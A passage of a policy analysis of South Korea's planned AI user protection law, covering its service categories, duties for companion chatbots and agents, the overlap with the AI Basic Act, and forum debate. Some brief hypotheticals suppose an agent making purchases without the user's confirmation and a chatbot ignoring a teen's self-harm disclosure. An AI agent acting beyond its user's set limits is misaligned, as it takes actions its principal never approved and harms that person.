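Ryu Shin-hwan, a part-time KMCC commissioner, described the planned law at a breakfast forum on 11 September. According to *방미통위, 'AI 이용자 보호법' 만든다* (2026), by Park Su-hyeong of ZDNet Korea, the law would cover AI services offered over information and communications networks. That includes almost any online chatbot, with no threshold like the AI Basic Act's list of high-impact uses. Companies would have to give users certain information and cover certain matters in their terms of service. Users would have the right to access AI services, to refuse them, and to decide about providing information. The Electronic Times's *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026) also lists a right to an explanation.

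The KMCC would also evaluate how well AI companies protected their users, and there would be a system for mediating disputes. The KMCC already evaluates telecoms carriers and large online services every year, so the AI evaluation might be yearly too, but neither report of the speech mentions how often it would take place.

The KCC's 2025 plan already included evaluation and mediation. The right to refuse seems to be new, and it is unclear how much it would require. It would matter less for a chatbot that users can simply close than for AI built into something people can't easily avoid, such as a customer-service line. There it might oblige the company to keep human staff available, which would cost far more than putting a notice on a screen.

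On 30 September the KMCC's chairman, Kim Jong-cheol, presented the new commission's policy programme, in which the user-protection law was not a high priority. Park Su-hyeong (박수형, 2026), in *방미통위 1기 청사진 공개…방송·OTT 통합 법제 추진*, reports that the KMCC promised a bill on broadcasting and streaming by December but would build a separate system for protecting AI users "in the medium to long term".

The KMCC planned to handle labelling separately, by amending the Network Act so that people who post AI-generated content must label it and nobody may remove or falsify the label. Portals and platforms would have to check for labels. If the Network Act covers labelling, the new user-protection law can leave out the subject on which the commission's earlier plan most clearly duplicated the AI Basic Act.

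### The outline of 30 November

Work on the law then went faster than the programme had suggested. On 30 November Kwon Eun-jung, a law professor at Gachon University, presented an outline of the law at a forum in Seoul. She leads a research group on it, part of work the commission began in 2024. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the science and communications committee, hosted the forum with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which had also worked on the January guide. Seo Hyo-bin of iNews24 gives the fullest account in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026).

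Kwon argued that the danger to users had moved from content to the design of services. A regulator can find illegal material posted in public and have it removed. But a chatbot talks to one person in private, and emotional dependence can build up over many conversations without outsiders noticing, as Nam Hyuk-woo of ZDNet Korea explains in *이주희 의원 "AI 정서적 의존·에이전트 위험, 실효성 있는 보호 체계 마련할 것"* (2026). A rule about design would also avoid the puzzle over "distribution" in the Network Act.

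The outline divides AI services into four types: generative, conversational, relational and agent. Relational services include chatbots that play a character or a companion. Agents carry out tasks for the user, such as making a purchase. A company's duties would depend on the type of service and its level of risk, but some acts would be forbidden to all of them:

- exploiting users' vulnerabilities
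- obstructing users who want to stop using or cancel a service
- distorting the AI's results for the benefit of the company or a third party

A shopping assistant that recommended a worse product because the seller had paid for it would presumably break the last of these rules.

Companies that provide companion chatbots would have the heaviest duties towards young people. They would have to limit designs that encourage dependence or excessive use, and connect users at risk of suicide or self-harm to professional counsellors. They would also have to check whether users were adolescents and turn on protective features by default for those who were. Young users and their legal guardians could ask the company to restrict hours or functions.

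An agent would have to stay within limits that the user sets and can change. The company would have to get the user's confirmation before important actions, keep a record of what the agent did, and provide a way to stop it at once. If an agent caused harm by acting without confirmation, the law would presume that the company was at fault. If an agent bought an unwanted plane ticket this way, for example, the company would have to show that it had not been careless.

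The types may be hard to tell apart. Kim Hwi-hong, a researcher at the institute that co-hosted the forum, said a general-purpose chatbot should have the same duties as a companion if it offers continuing emotional exchange. This makes sense, since teenagers can confide in an ordinary chatbot as easily as in one with a character's name. But his approach would also bring many more services under the strictest rules, and a company might not know which rules applied until it saw how people used its product.

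Kwon favored what she called co-regulation, in which the law would state users' rights and companies' minimum duties, and codes of conduct would set technical standards, such as those for checking ages. Industry, users and other interested parties would write the codes, and the government would approve them. Companies would have to meet each duty but could choose how, and the state would step in where self-regulation failed.

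The penalties are much heavier than those in the AI Basic Act. Companies that committed a prohibited act or disobeyed a correction order would pay a fine linked to revenue, and some serious violations would be crimes. Seo gives no percentage, but telecom law allows fines of 3 per cent for forced in-app payments. At that rate, a company with 100 billion won in relevant revenue could owe 3 billion won, a hundred times the AI Basic Act's maximum.

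### What happens when two laws apply

Under the outline, the new statute would be a special law that takes precedence over older laws on protecting AI users and fills gaps in them. If a company had already taken equivalent steps under an older law, the new law would adjust the duplicate duty. Kwon said this arrangement needed "very precise" linking clauses, because otherwise companies could face overlapping rules and excessive penalties.

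A chatbot company that already tells users they are dealing with AI, as Article 31 of the AI Basic Act requires, should therefore not have to design a second notice for the KMCC. In law professor Park's example of fourfold regulation, the bank could perhaps reuse the explanation it already gives under the credit law. The priority rule is also consistent with Article 5 of the AI Basic Act, which gives precedence to special provisions in other laws.

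The difficult part is deciding which steps are equivalent. The MSIT might accept a risk-management plan that the KMCC considered inadequate for a service with many teenage users, and it is unclear from the published accounts of the outline whose judgement would count. The credit also runs in only one direction, since work done for the KMCC could not count with the ministry until the government added the new law to the list in the AI Basic Act's decree. So the rule would remove a good deal of duplicate work, but companies would still answer to two agencies.

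### A teenager and a companion chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for hours every night and comes to depend on it. When she mentions hurting herself, it continues the conversation without telling her where to get help. She is harmed, and her parents want the company to change the service and pay compensation.

| | What the company must do | Who would act | What the family could get |
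|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | Tell her that the service uses generative AI, and mark its output | MSIT, with an investigation and a correction order | No compensation |
| Existing telecom law | Not harm users' interests or withhold important information | KMCC, with an investigation and a penalty | Possibly mediation |
| November outline | Check her age, turn on protections, limit designs that cause dependence, respond to the crisis, restrict use on request | Presumably the KMCC, with a correction order and a revenue-linked fine | Mediation |

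The same harm could happen even if the company complied fully with the AI Basic Act. A companion chatbot is not in itself a high-impact use, so the Act's heavier duties would not normally apply. The MSIT might still investigate a case this serious, but if the company had given the notice and marked the output, the ministry would have little to correct.

Telecom law, as the KMCC interprets it in its January guide, gives the commission more grounds to act, but the company could cite the Supreme Court's narrower interpretation in the Facebook case. The Network Act's rules to protect adolescents may not cover private chats.

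The outline is the only one of the three that addresses what went wrong, but its reported presumption of fault would not help the parents, because it covers agents that act without confirmation and not a companion chatbot that says the wrong thing. If mediation failed, the parents would have to sue and prove both that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm. The new duties might help them prove fault, because a court could compare the company's conduct with what the law required.

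Kim Ha-na, a lawyer at the firm Duyul, raised a similar case at the forum, in which a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot and the family sues. She pointed out that the company holds the design documents and logs, so the family can hardly prove anything without its help. She wanted companies to keep records of conversations and users to have a right to see them. For high-risk services, she proposed easing the victim's burden of proof or moving it to the company. She also asked for collective lawsuits, which would let an organisation claim damages if mediation failed.

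The access to records she proposes would help honest claimants and do little harm to careful companies, although long logs of intimate conversations are a privacy risk. Her proposal to shift the burden of proof is a larger step, because it is often hard to know why a young person came to harm, and a company might lose a case simply because nobody could establish the cause.

### Companies, prosecutors and the order of events

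Companies at the forum agreed that users needed protection but worried about overlapping regulation and paperwork. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, said it was unrealistic for a statute to specify each design feature. He wanted self-regulation to come first so that lawmakers could see which parts needed a law. The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, an industry body, was already drafting guidelines for character chatbots with Wrtn's participation. The guidelines cover disclosure that the character is an AI, crisis response, measures against over-dependence, and age checks.

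That list is close to Kwon's duties for companion chatbots. So Wrtn and the research group disagree less about what chatbot companies should do than about whether a regulator should be able to punish those that don't do it. A period of self-regulation would show which measures work at the companies that take part, but lawmakers would learn much less about the companies that stay out, which are the ones a statute is mainly for.

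Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association made a narrower objection. Many services run on a model that another company built, and she feared that their providers would be liable for technical features they cannot change. Kwon's outline, as reported, does not divide responsibility between the service provider and the model's developer. Han also said that more legal duties do not necessarily mean better protection.

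Oh Byoung-il, who heads the civic group Digital Justice Network, was concerned that the protections might require companies to check every user's age, including adults', to find out who is under age. He also asked whether the rules against addictive design should cover only adolescents, since the same designs affect adults. If those rules covered everyone, companies would have less need to check ages to apply them.

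Ko Eun-seop thought the ministries should first consult each other. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor in southern Seoul, expected that to take years and feared that victims of AI crime would have no defence in the meantime. She said that even a law the following year would be late. She wanted legislation to define the duty of care of AI developers and designers, their civil and criminal liability, and the technical documents and logs they must keep for investigators. The commission's plan supports her view of the pace, since it was still an outline more than two and a half years after the KCC announced it.

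But her proposals would also make it slower, because criminal liability for developers would bring more agencies into the negotiations and give companies more reason to resist. Ko Min-su, by then the KMCC's vice-chairman, took a milder position, saying that user protection should reflect each service's character and risk without holding back innovation. Lee, the host, promised to work for principles of user protection and specific responsibilities for companies, but did not promise to sponsor a bill.

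### One statute or several amendments

Kwon responded to the complaint about overlap by arguing that if the Assembly kept adding rules to separate laws, the burden on companies would grow and users would still be badly protected. In her view, amending the AI Basic Act, the Network Act and the privacy law one at a time would not be enough, and a single statute should cover users' rights, companies' duties, the role of the state and remedies.

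The presidential AI council, however, had just approved a framework for AI legislation on 6 November. Under the framework, ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (Park Jong-jin, 박종진, 2026). The council had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in the first 29 months of the 22nd Assembly, compared with 170 in all four years of the 21st. According to the Electronic Times's *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026), the council's vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, said that the AI Basic Act would be at the centre and that ministries would follow a common direction in their own laws.

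The count shows that AI is a popular subject with lawmakers, but a bill that mentions AI may impose no obligations on companies. The framework's order of preference is a more serious obstacle for the KMCC, because the commission would have to explain why amending an existing law would not be enough. The framework does not forbid a new law, however, and the commission could support its case by citing the framework's call for an immediate response when AI does harm.

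A package of bills on children makes that harder. In June Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party introduced amendments to the AI Basic Act and the Network Act, which ZDNet Korea describes in *조인철 의원, '우리아이 AI 안심 패키지법' 발의* (2026). The Network Act amendment would make providers of conversational AI verify users' age and identity, obtain a guardian's consent for minors, limit use when a guardian asks, and act on reports of dangers such as self-harm and drug abuse. Kwon's outline includes many of the same measures, so an amendment could achieve much of what it proposes, at least for minors. The amendment has little for adults, though, and its duties do not cover agents. ZDNet Korea does not name an enforcing agency. The MSIT would be responsible for the changes to the AI Basic Act, and the KMCC probably for the chatbot duties in the Network Act.

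Labels also show the limits of putting everything in one law. The AI Basic Act does not clearly oblige social networks and streaming services to keep an AI provider's label in place. At a seminar on 16 November, Park Ji-yeon, a partner at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, called for a separate law on this, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). The KMCC's planned Network Act amendment would fill the gap and probably make the commission the enforcer. On labels, then, the KMCC itself was choosing the piecemeal method that Kwon criticised.

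Another bill would give power to neither agency. On 2 September Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and other members introduced a bill on citizens' AI rights, which would let people demand an explanation or review of an AI's decision. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026), also from ZDNet Korea, reports that a new subcommittee would investigate violations of those rights and order corrections, and that a new committee under the president would coordinate policy. Its sponsors, too, describe it as a special law alongside the AI Basic Act. If the Assembly passed this bill and the KMCC's law, it would have to decide which would take precedence.

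### Where the ministry stood

As far as press coverage of the forum shows, the MSIT had not made its view of Kwon's outline public by the end of November. Neither of the two detailed reports mentions a speaker from the ministry. The ministry's other work that month gives some idea of what it preferred.

A study group that the ministry set up in March had met 49 times to prepare changes to the AI Basic Act. The main change would revise the categories of people and companies the Act covers, and the ministry planned a public hearing in December. ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry thought the discussion of agents was not yet mature enough for legislation and would write safety guidelines first. Kwon's group wanted a statute that set duties for agents and presumed fault. The KMCC also planned to issue guidance in early 2027 on protecting users of agents.

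The institute that co-hosted Kwon's forum had already presented a draft guide on agents on 12 November. The draft recommends that companies explain, among other things, what an agent may do, when it needs approval, how to stop it and how to seek redress. At the same event Park Tae-woong, who chairs one of the presidential AI council's divisions, said that the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first when an agent makes a purchase outside the user's instructions. Ahn reports his remarks in *"AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?⋯사업자가 1차 책임져야"* (2026). Park thus shared the research group's view of who should pay, although the council preferred amending existing laws to passing new ones.

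The ministry also accepted part of the argument about proof. It was preparing "AI for All", a state-supported programme in which three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, would offer AI services to the whole population. At a parliamentary audit in October, Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party asked who would be responsible if such a service gave someone wrong advice about claiming a basic pension. *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (2026), another report by Seo, quotes the ministry's written answer, which promised to ease users' burden of proof. The ministry said it would discuss terms of service under which companies investigate complaints and handle compensation, and ways for users to see the records they need.

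Kim Ha-na also asked for access to records, but she wanted it written into a statute. The ministry's method is quicker because it can negotiate terms with companies that receive state support without waiting for the Assembly. It does not cover the customers of companies outside the programme, and Kim Jang-gyeom said that even for companies in the programme, access to records should be guaranteed by law.
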